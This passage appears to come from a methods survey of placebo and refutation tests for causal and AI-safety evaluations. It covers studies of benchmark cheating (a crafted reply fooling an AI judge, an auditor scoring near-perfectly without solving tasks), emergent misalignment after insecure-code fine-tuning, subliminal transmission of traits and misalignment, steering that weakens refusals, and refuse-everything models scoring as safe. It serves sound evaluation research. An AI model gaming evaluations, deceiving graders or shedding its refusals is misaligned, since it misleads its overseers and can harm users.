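| Removing comments | 0.0026 | Random column gives 0.0015, subset 0.0016 | No causal interpretation |
| Edits between near-identical copies | 0.56 | Random column gives 0.57, simulated confounder 0.27; others not run | Small edits affect prediction |
| Edits between looser copies | −0.27 | Random column gives −0.27, simulated confounder −0.22; others not run | No consistent effect |
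| Number of layers | −0.0124 | All four reported as robust | Confounding explains the correlations |
| Units per layer (recurrent network) | Negative | All four reported as robust | No effect on single-token predictions |
| Hiding one type of code element instead of random tokens (BERT) | −0.15 for boolean operators | Random column changes nothing, "subset" near zero | Model only partly captures grammar |

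### Failures that point to the estimator

A failed test changed the conclusion for only one of the seven questions, the one about comments. With 6,664 Java methods, removing comments seemed to raise the recurrent network's cross-entropy by 0.0023, but adding a column of random numbers cut that estimate to 0.0011. Palacio and colleagues rightly declined to interpret the estimate causally.

Their diagnosis is less convincing. They list too little data, a mistaken causal graph and an unsuitable treatment as possible reasons, then conclude that hidden confounders are probably at work. But a random column is unrelated to any hidden confounder, so its effect on the estimate is not evidence that one exists. The estimator is a more likely cause, because do_code uses matching for yes-or-no treatments, and adding a column of noise can easily change a matching estimate.

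The retests also agree with each other. For the recurrent network, the estimate was 0.0011 with the random column and 0.0012 with the random subset; for GPT-2, it was 0.0015 and 0.0016. The two changes are unrelated but produced nearly the same result, so the original estimate was probably the outlier, perhaps because it came from a single unrepresentative set of matches while the retests averaged over many.

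The same fault appears in a study of prompts, where the right answer is available for comparison. *Rethinking Software Empirical Studies with Structural Causal Models* (2026) extended do_code to software research in general. Rodriguez-Cardenas, Garryyeva and colleagues asked GPT-3 to complete about 2,900 functions using three prompts. The control prompt contained a fragment of the code. The second contained only the function's signature (its name and inputs), and the third combined the signature, the fragment and a written description. The outcome was the edit distance between GPT-3's code and the original, on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower was better. They ran the shuffled placebo and random common cause tests.

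The matching estimate of the signature-only prompt's effect was 0.0042, but it more than doubled to 0.0090 when a random column was added. Two other methods, which weight or group the functions by propensity score, gave estimates of 0.0090 that barely changed when the column was added. Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues therefore trusted those two methods more.

The raw averages show that this was the right decision. The distance averaged 0.0481 with the control prompt, 0.0571 with the signature alone and 0.0398 with the longest prompt. The differences from the control are 0.0090 and −0.0083, exactly what the two stable methods returned. This is expected, because the researchers put essentially every function through all three prompts, which leaves no differences between the groups' functions to adjust for. The random common cause test correctly identified a noisy estimate, but subtracting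 the averages would have given the same quantity directly.

Yet the paper mainly concludes that prompts had no statistically significant effect and that features such as code length produced the apparent improvement. Code length cannot explain the improvement if the same code appears in every group. The non-significant p-values, 0.42 and 0.29, come from matching, which had just performed poorly. The two preferred methods gave p-values of 0.001 for both prompts. Elsewhere the paper describes the longest prompt's benefit as marginal but statistically significant, which fits its data better.

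### Wrong estimates that pass

Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues also tried an *instrumental variable*, which influences the treatment and affects the outcome only through it. Such a variable lets an analyst estimate an effect even when some confounders are unmeasured. For example, a lottery for places on a training course can be used to estimate the effect of taking the course. The study used the prompt's word count and vocabulary size. Both depend heavily on the function being completed, and some functions are harder to complete than others, so the requirement that they affect the outcome only through the treatment is almost certainly not met.

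The resulting estimate for the signature-only prompt was 0.14, about fifteen times the difference that the experiment shows. It passed both tests, since the placebo gave −0.0003 and the random column left the estimate at 0.14. This is the clearest published example here of a wrong estimate passing a refutation test, because we know roughly what the right number is from the study's design.

For the longest prompt the estimate was again 0.14, which has the wrong sign. This time it failed the tests, because the placebo effect was 0.035 and adding a random column cut the estimate to 0.036. Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues call the instrumental results inconclusive and suggest that the model needs more variables, but they also describe the placebo effects as almost zero in every case, "which means that the estimation is valid". The placebo effect for the longest prompt was a quarter of the estimate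 and four times the size of the real difference between the prompts.

Even a placebo effect of exactly zero would not have shown that word count is a valid instrument, which is the most doubtful assumption.

Palacio and colleagues have a similar pair of estimates for near-identical copies of code, which differ only in details such as names, layout and comments. They estimated how the number of edits between two copies affects the difference in cross-entropy. Adjusting for code features gave effects between 0.56 and 0.87, depending on the model. Using the number of word fragments as an instrument gave effects hundreds of times smaller, between 0.0008 and 0.0018. At least one set must be badly wrong as an estimate of this effect, but adding the random column barely changed either set.

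Adding the simulated confounder roughly halved the larger estimates. Palacio and colleagues nevertheless describe the results as stable and conclude that small edits affect prediction. A halving is hard to interpret without knowing how strong the simulated confounder was, but estimates that change this much are not stable. They did not run the placebo or subset test on these data, citing too few examples. This is puzzling because shuffling 666 rows is easy, and they give the same reason for skipping the tests on the looser copies, of which they had 8,097.

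The paper's BERT results appear to contain clerical errors. The paper counts subset estimates near zero as support, although by its own definition a subset estimate should stay close to the original. A placebo estimate should be near zero, so the column is probably mislabelled. One entry in the column is 5.9, for a similarity score that cannot exceed 1. A missing exponent would explain this. Readers cannot tell from the table which test the model passed.

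### Reassurance about an effect of zero

The study of bugs used 64,722 methods in buggy and corrected versions. The estimated effect on GPT-2's cross-entropy was −0.0002, and the placebo effect was 0.0001. Palacio and colleagues count this as a pass, but a placebo test is of little use when the original estimate is already about zero, because a placebo cannot bring it much closer to zero. For one recurrent network, the estimate was −0.000023 and the simulated confounder changed its sign, yet they count this result as robust too.

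The useful check on the claim that bugs make no difference would have been an equivalence test, with its margin set by the smallest change in cross-entropy that would matter.

They also infer that confounding is present, and none of the refuters tests this inference. The distributions of cross-entropy for buggy and corrected code were 0.67 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, but the estimated causal effect was close to zero, so they conclude that something else, such as code length, produced the association. However, the first number depends on how much the two distributions overlap, while the second is a difference between averages in units of cross-entropy, so a large value of the first and a small value of the second need not conflict.

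The explanation is also doubtful because the paper's buggy and corrected methods differed in length by only 0.06 on the same scale, so length can have caused little bias.

The same problem arises with the number of layers in GPT-2. It had a correlation of 0.725 with the probability the model gave to the correct token in one category, which includes brackets and semicolons. The estimated effect was 0.018, which Palacio and colleagues call extremely low and attribute to confounding by code features. If 0.018 is the effect of *one* extra layer, as it would be in an ordinary regression, then going from 6 layers to 24 raises the probability by 0.32, which is a large effect. The researchers also chose the number of layers themselves, so a code feature such as the length of a test program cannot have influenced it. Adding a random column left the estimate unchanged, but the mistake is in how Palacio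 and colleagues interpreted it.

### What happens when the clock moves

*From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving* reports the cleanest set of passes. The researchers trained a causal model on drone recordings of German motorways, using 47 variables to predict whether a car would change lane. They used DoWhy to check five effects on the probability of a lane change. For instance, going from a centred position to moving right raised the probability by 0.498. The estimate was −0.001 with a placebo treatment, 0.501 with an added random common cause and 0.505 on a random 80 per cent of the data. The other four effects, which ranged in size from 0.379 to 0.488, were about as steady.

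A later experiment in the same paper illustrates its warning that passing the tests does not prove causality. The original data covered the five seconds before a car reached the lane marking, when many cars were already drifting sideways. When the researchers instead used the five seconds before any sideways motion began, the effects of sideways speed and acceleration fell from about 0.4–0.6 to 0.07–0.09.

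So most of the large effect came from measuring the lane change after it had begun. A driver who has begun to move right is already doing what the model is supposed to predict. Shuffling, adding noise and taking random subsets could not reveal this, because they don't change when the measurements were taken.

The researchers then removed both sideways-motion variables and retrained the model. Its accuracy score for the last second before sideways motion began fell only from 78.5 to 78.1 per cent. They reasonably take this as confirmation that their method can identify unimportant variables. The result also means that the variable with the largest effect in the refutation table was nearly useless for predicting a lane change that had not yet started.

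There are two smaller reasons to be cautious about the passes. The paper describes the five effects as "representative" and does not use numerically unstable estimates as its main evidence, so readers cannot tell how many other effects the researchers tried. The data are also individual moments from continuous recordings, so if the subset test dropped moments one by one, most of them would still have had near-duplicates in the remaining data.

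*Transparency challenges in policy evaluation with causal machine learning* lists refutation tests among the tools that can give some insight into causal effects. The learned system in this paper is the estimator itself, a *causal forest*, which combines thousands of decision trees to estimate how an effect varies between people. From 15,360 responses to an Australian survey, the forest estimates that each extra year of education raises income by 5,753 dollars, with a standard error of 316.

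The forest adjusts for 34 background variables, mostly about family. The paper rightly notes that important confounders are probably missing and that an established instrumental-variable design would be more convincing. A placebo test could not rule out missing confounders. Shuffled years of schooling would show no effect even if unmeasured ambition accounted for half of the 5,753 dollars, and shuffling the incomes instead would have the same limitation.

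### The tests in AI assurance

In *AI assurance using causal inference*, Svetovidov, Rahman and Batarseh (2021) propose using causal inference to support claims about AI systems. They suggest that engineers draw a causal graph of their data before building a model, partly to decide which variables should be its inputs and outputs. They also run DoWhy's placebo test, but on data about American state laws rather than about an AI system.

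Svetovidov and colleagues estimate how a treatment, whether a state passed a technology law in a given year, affects the number of internet users the following year. Matching on state funds and population density, they found an average increase of 828,407 users per law. When they replaced the treatment with random values, the estimate was 2,876, with a p-value of 0.47. They conclude that the model is consistent and that the number of internet users would make a good output for a learning algorithm.

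The data cast doubt on the estimate. Alaska had only about 540,000 internet users in total. Alabama passed technology laws in two of the four years listed, and its number of users rose by roughly half a million over the whole period. A likely explanation is that populous states have more internet users and may also pass more laws. The analysis adjusts for population density but not for population, and the placebo test could not have detected this problem.

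None of these five studies applies any of the three tests to a claim that a learned system is safe. Their outcomes are prediction errors, edit distances, lane changes, incomes and internet users. For someone checking a safety claim, they provide evidence about how people interpret the test results.

Official standards for AI evaluations cover more than these tests do. The European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, calls for developers of the most capable models to carry out evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. *Internal validity* means that a result reflects what happened in the evaluation, not faulty methods. A hidden difference between two batches of prompts would violate it. The Code does not prescribe DoWhy's tests, and a shuffled placebo alone would not establish internal validity.

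Some system cards, the reports developers publish with new models, include a control that is closer to a real placebo. Researchers alter a model's internal activity in a random direction and compare the effect with that of a change they believe is meaningful.

Refutation tests fit more directly into safety cases. Safety engineers call a specific reason to doubt part of an argument a *defeater*, and they can record it in the diagram of the case beside the part it challenges. Suppose a developer claims that a filter cuts useful answers to dangerous requests from 12 to 2 per cent. A batch of new requests that gets past the filter would count against the claim. Evidence that the grader misses harmful answers would count against the data. A suspicion that the requests tested with the filter were easier to refuse than those tested without it would undermine the inference from the data to the claim,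 even if the data were accurate.

The developer then has to answer each defeater with evidence, narrow the claim, or leave the doubt on record for whoever must decide whether to accept it. Running the same requests without the filter would test the suspicion that they were easier. A shuffled placebo would not, although it could address a different doubt, such as a suspected bug in the script that calculates the two rates. Writing the doubt down first makes it easy to see when a test doesn't address it. In the studies above, researchers instead ran a standard set of refuters and decided afterwards what a pass meant.

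## Placebo experiments on models and benchmarks

A level claim has no treatment to shuffle, but an evaluator can instead replace the model with a program that ignores every question. The right score for such a program is usually obvious, and a benchmark that gives a different score has a fault in its tasks or grading. Similar checks rerun the experiment after replacing the training data or the intervention with something that is supposed to have no effect.

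### Models that do nothing

AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular benchmark in 2024, used an AI judge to pick the better of a model's answer and a reference answer to each instruction. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested "null models" that gave the same reply to all 805 instructions. Plain replies, including some containing praise for their own accuracy, won less than 1 per cent of comparisons. A reply crafted to confuse the judge won 86.5 per cent after a correction for length, compared with 57.5 per cent for the best verified real model.

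The judge was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the percentages are out of date. The gap between the plain and crafted replies still matters, because a designer who tried only plain ones would have concluded that the judge was sound. A plain constant reply is a true placebo that detects accidental leniency, while a crafted reply acts on the judge and so measures how easily someone could cheat.

Agents take actions through software tools, so the natural placebo is an agent that takes no actions. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, audited ten benchmarks and found faults in the tasks of seven and in the grading of seven. One of the ten, τ-bench, includes simulated customer service for an airline. In 38 per cent of the airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent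 passes if the booking records end up unchanged. An agent that returned only empty responses therefore scored 38 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for an agent built on GPT-4o.

The GPT-4o agent may have earned some of its passes by reading the ticket rules and correctly declining, so subtracting 38 from 35 doesn't show that it achieved nothing. The placebo shows that the score can't distinguish those passes from inaction. Counting them would require reading the transcripts.

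*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends that benchmark designers run a null agent on every task and treat any task that gives it a score above zero as flawed. The team's automated auditor actively looked for ways to cheat. It reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving a task, mostly by exploiting weaknesses that a null agent would not trigger. After the team patched the benchmarks, the original exploits almost stopped working, but a new audit found others. Only four of the patches cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half.

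Graders need the same check, because an AI judge can give credit to an agent that produced nothing. In a pilot for *OmniStepBench* (2026), the main judge gave nonzero scores to some empty outputs. *OmniStepBench* now sends suspicious scores to a judge from another model family, which can set them to zero. This corrects only undeserved credit, so a good answer that the main judge scored too low keeps its low score.

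An empty submission also can't reveal a task that nobody could pass. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use. An idle agent would score zero on those tasks whether or not they worked. *BIABench* (2026), which tests agents on analysing microscope images, therefore checks both ends of its scale. An empty folder scores zero on every task, and the correct answers, submitted as an agent's output, score about 1.0 wherever an answer file exists.

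A grader can judge both extremes correctly and still misjudge cases between them. *Back to Basics* (2026), which covers agents that use websites, gave its graders empty recordings, and the graders rejected all of them. A person who audited real recordings still found eight tasks with faulty requirements. One check, for example, passed agents that joined a meeting without its passcode.

### A model that refuses everything

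The impossible airline tasks resemble small safety tests, because the right response is to take no action. Many safety benchmarks consist entirely of such tasks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) classifies 40 agent safety benchmarks and finds that 24 measure only unsafe behaviour. A model gets a perfect score on such a benchmark if it refuses every request or is too incompetent to carry out a harmful task.

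That perfect score is accurate. A model that refuses everything does no harm on the test requests, and a level claim to that effect is true. But developers usually want to claim that their model recognises dangerous requests and declines those specifically. A test containing only harmful requests can't support this claim, because it doesn't show whether the model treats harmless requests differently.

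Attackers sometimes disguise a request with an encoding, and benchmarks of such attacks normally send only harmful requests. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) also disguised harmless requests on matching themes. They subtracted the refusal rate for harmless requests from the rate for harmful ones and called the result the *harm gap*, which is zero for a model that refuses everything.

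| Model | Harmful refused, plain text | Harmless refused, plain text | Harmful refused, disguised | Harmless refused, disguised | Harm gap, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% | 61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% | 45 |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% | 28 |

Llama is the safest of the four under disguise if only harmful requests are counted, although it treats harmful and harmless requests exactly alike. By the same measure, Mistral appears to become far safer when the attacker disguises the request. This measure can also miss an improvement. Across three stages of safety and other training on one set of base weights, refusal of disguised harmful requests went from 99 to 94 per cent, which looks slightly worse if it is a change at all, while the harm gap rose from 20 to 46 points.

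The experiments used small models and mostly one type of disguise. Llama kept an 18-point gap with a second encoding, so the total loss of discrimination occurred in only one model with one encoding. Zhang and colleagues take no position on whether refusing all disguised text is bad behaviour, since few honest users send it.

Harmless prompts can also show that a grader is unreliable. Zhang and colleagues used an automatic judge of attack success to grade answers to harmless, undisguised prompts, which contained no attack. The judge classified 61 to 70 per cent of the answers as successful attacks, so the team dropped attack success from their results.

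Including both kinds of case isn't enough if the formula ignores one of them. R-Judge shows a model records of agents at work and asks whether each is unsafe. It reports F1, which combines *precision* (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with *recall* (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 52.7 per cent, the share of records that are unsafe. Its F1 is therefore 0.690. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that five of 21 real models scored lower. The program's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on safe and unsafe records, is 0.5, the same as for a coin toss.

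A designer can go further and choose a formula under which trivial strategies score nothing. *Trust No Tool* (2026) tests defences that accept or reject an agent's tool calls, and scores them as:

G = max(0, 100 − (ρ + ½) × A − 1.5 × R)

A is the percentage of malicious calls accepted, R is the percentage of normal calls rejected, and ρ sets the penalty for accepting a malicious call. G is zero for a defence that rejects everything, because R is then 100, and also for one that accepts everything, provided ρ is at least ½. People can reasonably disagree about ρ because it depends on how bad they judge each error to be, but no plausible value rewards a defence for ignoring the content of the calls.

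### Placebo training

Experiments on training need a different placebo, because they test how the training data changed the model. *Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. When Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security holes, it began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it recommended violence as a way to make quick cash. They called this *emergent misalignment*.

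Comparing the fine-tuned model only with the original would not rule out that any fine-tuning, or training on a large amount of code, might damage a model's safety training. So Betley and colleagues trained one set of control models on secure code and another on "educational" insecure code, which the user had requested for a legitimate reason. In an example reproduced in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the user in the ordinary insecure-code dataset asks for a profile form. In the educational version, the user sets the same task but says they are checking a security scanner and want flaws for it to detect.

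Neither control produced the broad misalignment. The secure-code result is evidence against fine-tuning in general, or code in general, as the cause. The educational result is more surprising, because those models also learned to write insecure code. The context differed, which led Betley and colleagues to suggest that the misalignment came from the intent implied by the original data, in which an assistant slipped flaws into the work of someone who hadn't asked for them.

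A secure-code control isolates the effect of the flaws in the code only if users ask for the same things in both datasets. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) provides controls matched this way for twelve of thirteen harmful datasets in the EMERGE benchmark. Each control uses the same prompts, training settings and random seed as the harmful version, but replaces the bad answers with good ones.

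Across eight models, the controls showed almost no misalignment, even though they faced the same EMERGE questions. The benchmark's pointed questions about dangerous subjects therefore do not provoke bad answers from every model.

Domingues and colleagues trained each model once on each dataset. Using the same seed in both arms removes one source of difference, but a single pair of runs can't show how much the gap would vary with other seeds.

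Control arms can also explain patterns across models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models with better initial alignment deteriorated more after training on insecure code, with a correlation of −0.60. The paper acknowledges that these models may simply be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind. A natural way to test this is to check whether the initially best-aligned models also deteriorated most after training on secure code, which every model received as a control.

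### Training data that only looks inert

Secure code worked as a placebo because training on it barely changed the models' answers to the questions asked. Nobody could have established that by reading the code, because a model can pick up a trait from data that appears unrelated to that trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect, *subliminal learning*, in 2025.

In their experiment, a *teacher* model generates training data for a *student* model. The researchers give the teacher a trait, for example by telling it that it loves owls, and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They filter the output to remove any reference to the trait, then fine-tune the student on the rest. The student starts as a copy of the same base model, without the trait. After fine-tuning, it names owls as its favourite animal more often. Cloud and colleagues found that misalignment could spread in this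 way too.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the work and extended it to actors and politicians. They compared each student with a control student that had learned from an ordinary model's numbers. With the model Qwen2.5-7B, control students named Donald Trump in about 0.06 per cent of answers. Students whose teacher had a preference for him did so in about 78 per cent.

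It seems unlikely that anyone could have spotted this in the data. A statistical classifier trained to distinguish numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from those of an ordinary model scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.50. The researchers expected shorter numbers to transmit the trait less strongly because they can hold less hidden information, but one-digit numbers generally transmitted it more strongly than three-digit ones.

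The effect is not universal. Ministral-8B showed almost none, and Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after learning from teachers that preferred those animals. Researchers also disagree about the cause. The most obvious explanation is that imitating a near-copy of itself pulls a student's internal settings towards the teacher's, which fits the finding that numbers mostly fail to carry traits between different models. But *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites one group that attributes the effect to a popular lightweight fine-tuning method, and another that passed a trait between different architectures using ordinary language.

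Ordinary language can carry traits within one model family too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher model paraphrased existing text without changing its meaning. The student models clearly acquired two of the five traits tested, weakly acquired two others and did not acquire the fifth.

The source of placebo data therefore matters as much as its content. Suppose a lab worries that a dataset makes models deceptive, and builds a control dataset, meant to be harmless, by asking a model already trained on the suspect data to write about gardening. If the control data also passes on the deception, models trained on either dataset will look equally deceptive, and the lab will wrongly conclude that the suspect data isn't the cause.

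Harmless data can also weaken refusals. Domingues and colleagues cite work from 2023 onwards in which fine-tuning on small, benign datasets made models less likely to refuse harmful requests. In the study by van der Weijden and colleagues, Qwen originally refused 20 to 25 per cent of questions about its favourite politician. Refusals stayed in that range after training on numbers generated by an ordinary model, but fell after training on numbers from a teacher model with a favourite politician, so fine-tuning on numbers alone did not cause the fall.

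Changing a model's internal activity carries a similar risk. In *activation steering*, researchers add a fixed pattern of numbers, called a direction, to the model's internal state as it runs, to strengthen or weaken a trait. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found that steering towards traits with no obvious link to refusal could make models more or less willing to comply with harmful requests. The effect depended mainly on how much the steering direction overlapped with the one associated with refusal. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, removed most of the damage while keeping most of the intended effect, which suggests that the two can largely be separated.

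The random-direction control found in some system cards shows what a disturbance of the same strength does on its own. That disturbance may not be harmless, since Korznikov and colleagues have reported that even random directions can make models more compliant with harmful requests. One random direction is also too few for a comparison. With nineteen, the chosen direction would have the largest effect by luck one time in twenty if it were no different from a random one.

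A random direction is also a poor substitute for a meaningful one. In a space of d dimensions, the overlap between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about 1/√d, on a scale where 1 means identical, which is under 0.02 for 4,096 dimensions. A random direction therefore barely overlaps with the refusal direction, whereas a direction for some unrelated trait may overlap with it substantially. If researchers want to show that steering towards honesty has a special effect on safety, they should compare it with steering towards other traits as well as in random directions.

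### Comparing with a placebo arm

Unlike a shuffled column, placebo training or steering can only be assumed to have no effect on the model, and this assumption is often wrong. Researchers therefore have to compare the safeguard with a placebo arm, meaning models that received the matched placebo and went through the same evaluation.

A made-up example shows the difference this makes. A developer fine-tunes a chatbot on 5,000 dialogues in which an assistant declines dangerous requests and explains why. As a placebo, the developer fine-tunes another copy on 5,000 dialogues about cooking and travel, with the same length, format and author. Each model then answers 1,000 dangerous requests and 1,000 harmless ones, drawn at random from the same pool.

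| Model | Harmful help on dangerous requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 12% | 3% |
| Placebo dialogues | 8% | 9% |
| Safety dialogues | 6% | 10% |

The developer reports that training on safety dialogues halved harmful help, from 12 to 6 per cent. The difference has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But training on dialogues about cooking and travel also reduced harmful help, by 4 points. That leaves 2 points to attribute to the content of the safety dialogues, with a standard error of 1.1, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The developer would need about 2,500 dangerous requests per arm for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of 2 points. Both kinds of training made the chatbot more reluctant to answer anything (see the refusal column), which may explain why both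 reduced harmful help.

An analyst who expected zero from the placebo would also be wrong to treat the 4-point result as refuting the whole analysis. Harmful help did fall by 6 points, and a customer choosing between the old chatbot and the new one can rely on that figure. The 2-point figure matters to anyone who wants to know whether the *safety content* works, such as another company considering buying the dialogues.

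Placebo training can also increase harmful help. If fine-tuning on cooking and travel had weakened the chatbot's refusals and raised harmful help to 17 per cent, the safety content would account for a reduction of 11 points, 5 of which only offset the harm done by fine-tuning itself. The developer might then get a better chatbot by looking for a training method that weakens refusals less.

More requests would not show how much results vary between training runs, because each row in the table describes a single run. Five placebo runs with different random seeds might give 5, 7, 8, 9 and 11 per cent, and a safety run at 6 would fall within that range. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained their student models with five seeds for this reason.

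Zero can be the wrong baseline for differences between models, even when nothing has changed them. Among the four models that Zhang and colleagues tested, the highest and lowest rates of refusing disguised harmful requests differed by 8 points. Four identical models would also differ, because each model's answers vary slightly from run to run. The researchers simulated this and found a typical spread of 4 points, with 7 or less in 95 per cent of simulations. The observed spread is only 1 point above that range.

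### Choosing what to match

A placebo arm rules out only the explanations that it shares with the real treatment. For emergent misalignment, the possible comparisons look like this:

| Compared with training on insecure code | What both arms share | What could still explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Starting point | Any fine-tuning, code, the prompts, the flaws |
| Secure code, different prompts | Fine-tuning, code | The prompts, the flaws |
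| Secure code, same prompts | Fine-tuning, code, the prompts | The flaws and what they imply |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | Fine-tuning, code, the flaws | The reason given in the prompt |

Every row leaves some rival explanation open, and a developer can always choose the match that makes the safeguard look best. Developers can respond by listing the rival explanations first, ideally with help from someone who doubts the claim, and then building an arm for each one that people find plausible. This can take many training runs, because three features that can each be present or absent make eight combinations, and each combination may need several runs.

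Some designs learn more from each arm by removing one ingredient at a time. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) compares students trained on a teacher's real number sequences, on sequences redrawn at random from the teacher's preferred first numbers, and on a control model's sequences. If the redrawn sequences pass on the trait as well as the real ones, the frequencies of those numbers are enough to carry it. If they do no better than the control, transmission depends on something the redrawing destroyed, such as the order of the numbers.

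Zhang and colleagues did the same with disguised requests. The attacks they studied wrap the disguised text in instructions that present it as encoded, so they added an arm with the same instructions around ordinary text. The instructions caused most of the loss in discrimination on two of the four models, and the disguise caused most of it on a third. The result of such a comparison on one model may therefore not hold for another.

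A placebo rarely matches the real treatment perfectly, and even small remaining differences are worth reporting with the results. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), the control teachers' prompts had the same template and number of traits as the real teachers' prompts, but not always the same length. Length probably matters little there, but it could matter a great deal when testing a safeguard that adds a long warning to every request.

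A placebo arm can also match the treatment too closely. A dummy filter that adds the same extra words as the real one is the right comparison for a claim about the effect of blocking. For a claim about the filter as a whole, this comparison removes the part of the filter's effect that comes from the extra words, which is the same error as adjusting for a mediator.

Two arms can also agree because the evaluator asked the wrong questions. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The resulting model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, so comparing it with a secure-code model would have shown almost no difference. When the researchers added a system prompt about coding, which resembled the original training data, substantial misalignment returned on two of the eight questions.

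## Experiments that change irrelevant features of an evaluation

In that last experiment, the result depended on the system prompt. Every evaluation has features like this that nobody meant to test, such as the wording of the instructions, the order of the answer options or the software that passes the question to the model. A developer who reports a harm rate usually wants readers to believe that the rate would be about the same if these details changed.

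DoWhy's random common cause test adds an irrelevant variable after the model has answered, so it can't show whether irrelevant features of a request change the model's behaviour. An evaluator might draw a random four-digit number for each of 1,000 dangerous requests. Adding the numbers to the finished results as an extra column leaves all 1,000 verdicts unchanged, so the estimate hardly moves, however fragile the model's behaviour is. If the evaluator instead puts each number at the top of its request, like a ticket reference, and sends the requests again, the model may answer differently. If the rate of harmful answers then rises from 2 to 9 per cent, the original 2 per cent may hold only for requests without ticket numbers.

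The evaluator should also resend the original requests, because a model's answers vary from run to run. If the rate sometimes reaches 9 per cent on unchanged requests, the ticket numbers may have had no effect.

### A definition of irrelevance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give this idea a formal definition. Let X be the input to a model f, and let Z be a feature that should not matter. X(z) is the input as it would have been with Z set to the value z and everything else unchanged. The model is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if, on almost every input,

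f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

For example, changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a restaurant review should not change how favourable a program judges the review to be. A language model can give different answers to the same input, so the natural safety test compares the probability of a harmful answer to X(z) with the probability of a harmful answer to X(z′).

Analysts often cannot check invariance directly because nobody can produce the second version of an input. Veitch and colleagues work out what an analyst can check instead. For example, a program might predict a film's star rating from the text of a review, where the film's genre should not matter. The reviewer's opinion shapes the text, so the rating is the cause and the text is the effect. In this case, an invariant program's predictions will be unrelated to genre among reviews with the same true rating.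 If the text is the cause, as when a program predicts how many readers will mark a product review as helpful, the analyst may instead need to check whether predictions are unrelated to the irrelevant feature across all reviews. An analyst who has the causal direction wrong may therefore run the wrong check.

Even the right check can miss a failure, because it compares groups of inputs, while invariance is defined for single inputs. For example, if changing the genre made two reviews swap predictions, the distribution of predictions would stay the same. An evaluator of a language model can test single inputs directly by writing both versions of a request and running them, and one pair that reliably gets different answers is enough to disprove invariance.

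The analyst still has to decide what belongs in Z. A program that predicts how helpful a review is should perhaps ignore the reviewer's enthusiasm, but Veitch and colleagues point out that enthusiastic customers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which are more helpful.

### Safety scores inside a scaffold

Most safety benchmarks send a question straight to the model and score the reply, but companies often deploy models inside a *scaffold*, which is software that splits up tasks, gives the model tools or combines several of its answers. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether safety scores hold when the model runs inside a scaffold.

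The six models, all current in February 2026, were Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Gringras put 2,617 benchmark questions to them in four ways:

- Direct: the model receives the question and replies.
- ReAct: the model can reason in steps and use a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the prompt.
- Critic: a second copy of the model reviews the answer for danger, bias, flattery and error, and the first copy may revise it once.
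- Map-reduce: the model breaks the question into sub-questions, answers each one separately and combines the answers.

After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained. Across all benchmarks, 75.9 per cent of direct answers were safe, against 75.1 per cent with ReAct, 75.0 per cent with the critic and 68.6 per cent with map-reduce. Gringras had preregistered an equivalence margin of 2 points. The 90 per cent intervals for ReAct (−1.2 to −0.3 points) and the critic (−1.4 to −0.3) lie inside it, so both scaffolds count as equivalent to direct prompting, although both are also significantly worse. Map-reduce, at −7.3 points, is far outside the margin.

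The results on individual benchmarks look less conclusive. The table gives each scaffold's change in percentage points, with an asterisk where the change passes the equivalence test.

| Benchmark | Questions | Direct score | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social bias) | 800 | 90.8% | −0.2* | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Sycophancy (resisting the user's opinion) | 500 | 33.8% | +0.3* | +2.1 | +0.2 |
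| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 83.5% | +0.6* | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench (refusing only what is dangerous) | 500 | 74.5% | −5.2 | −0.5* | +6.7 |

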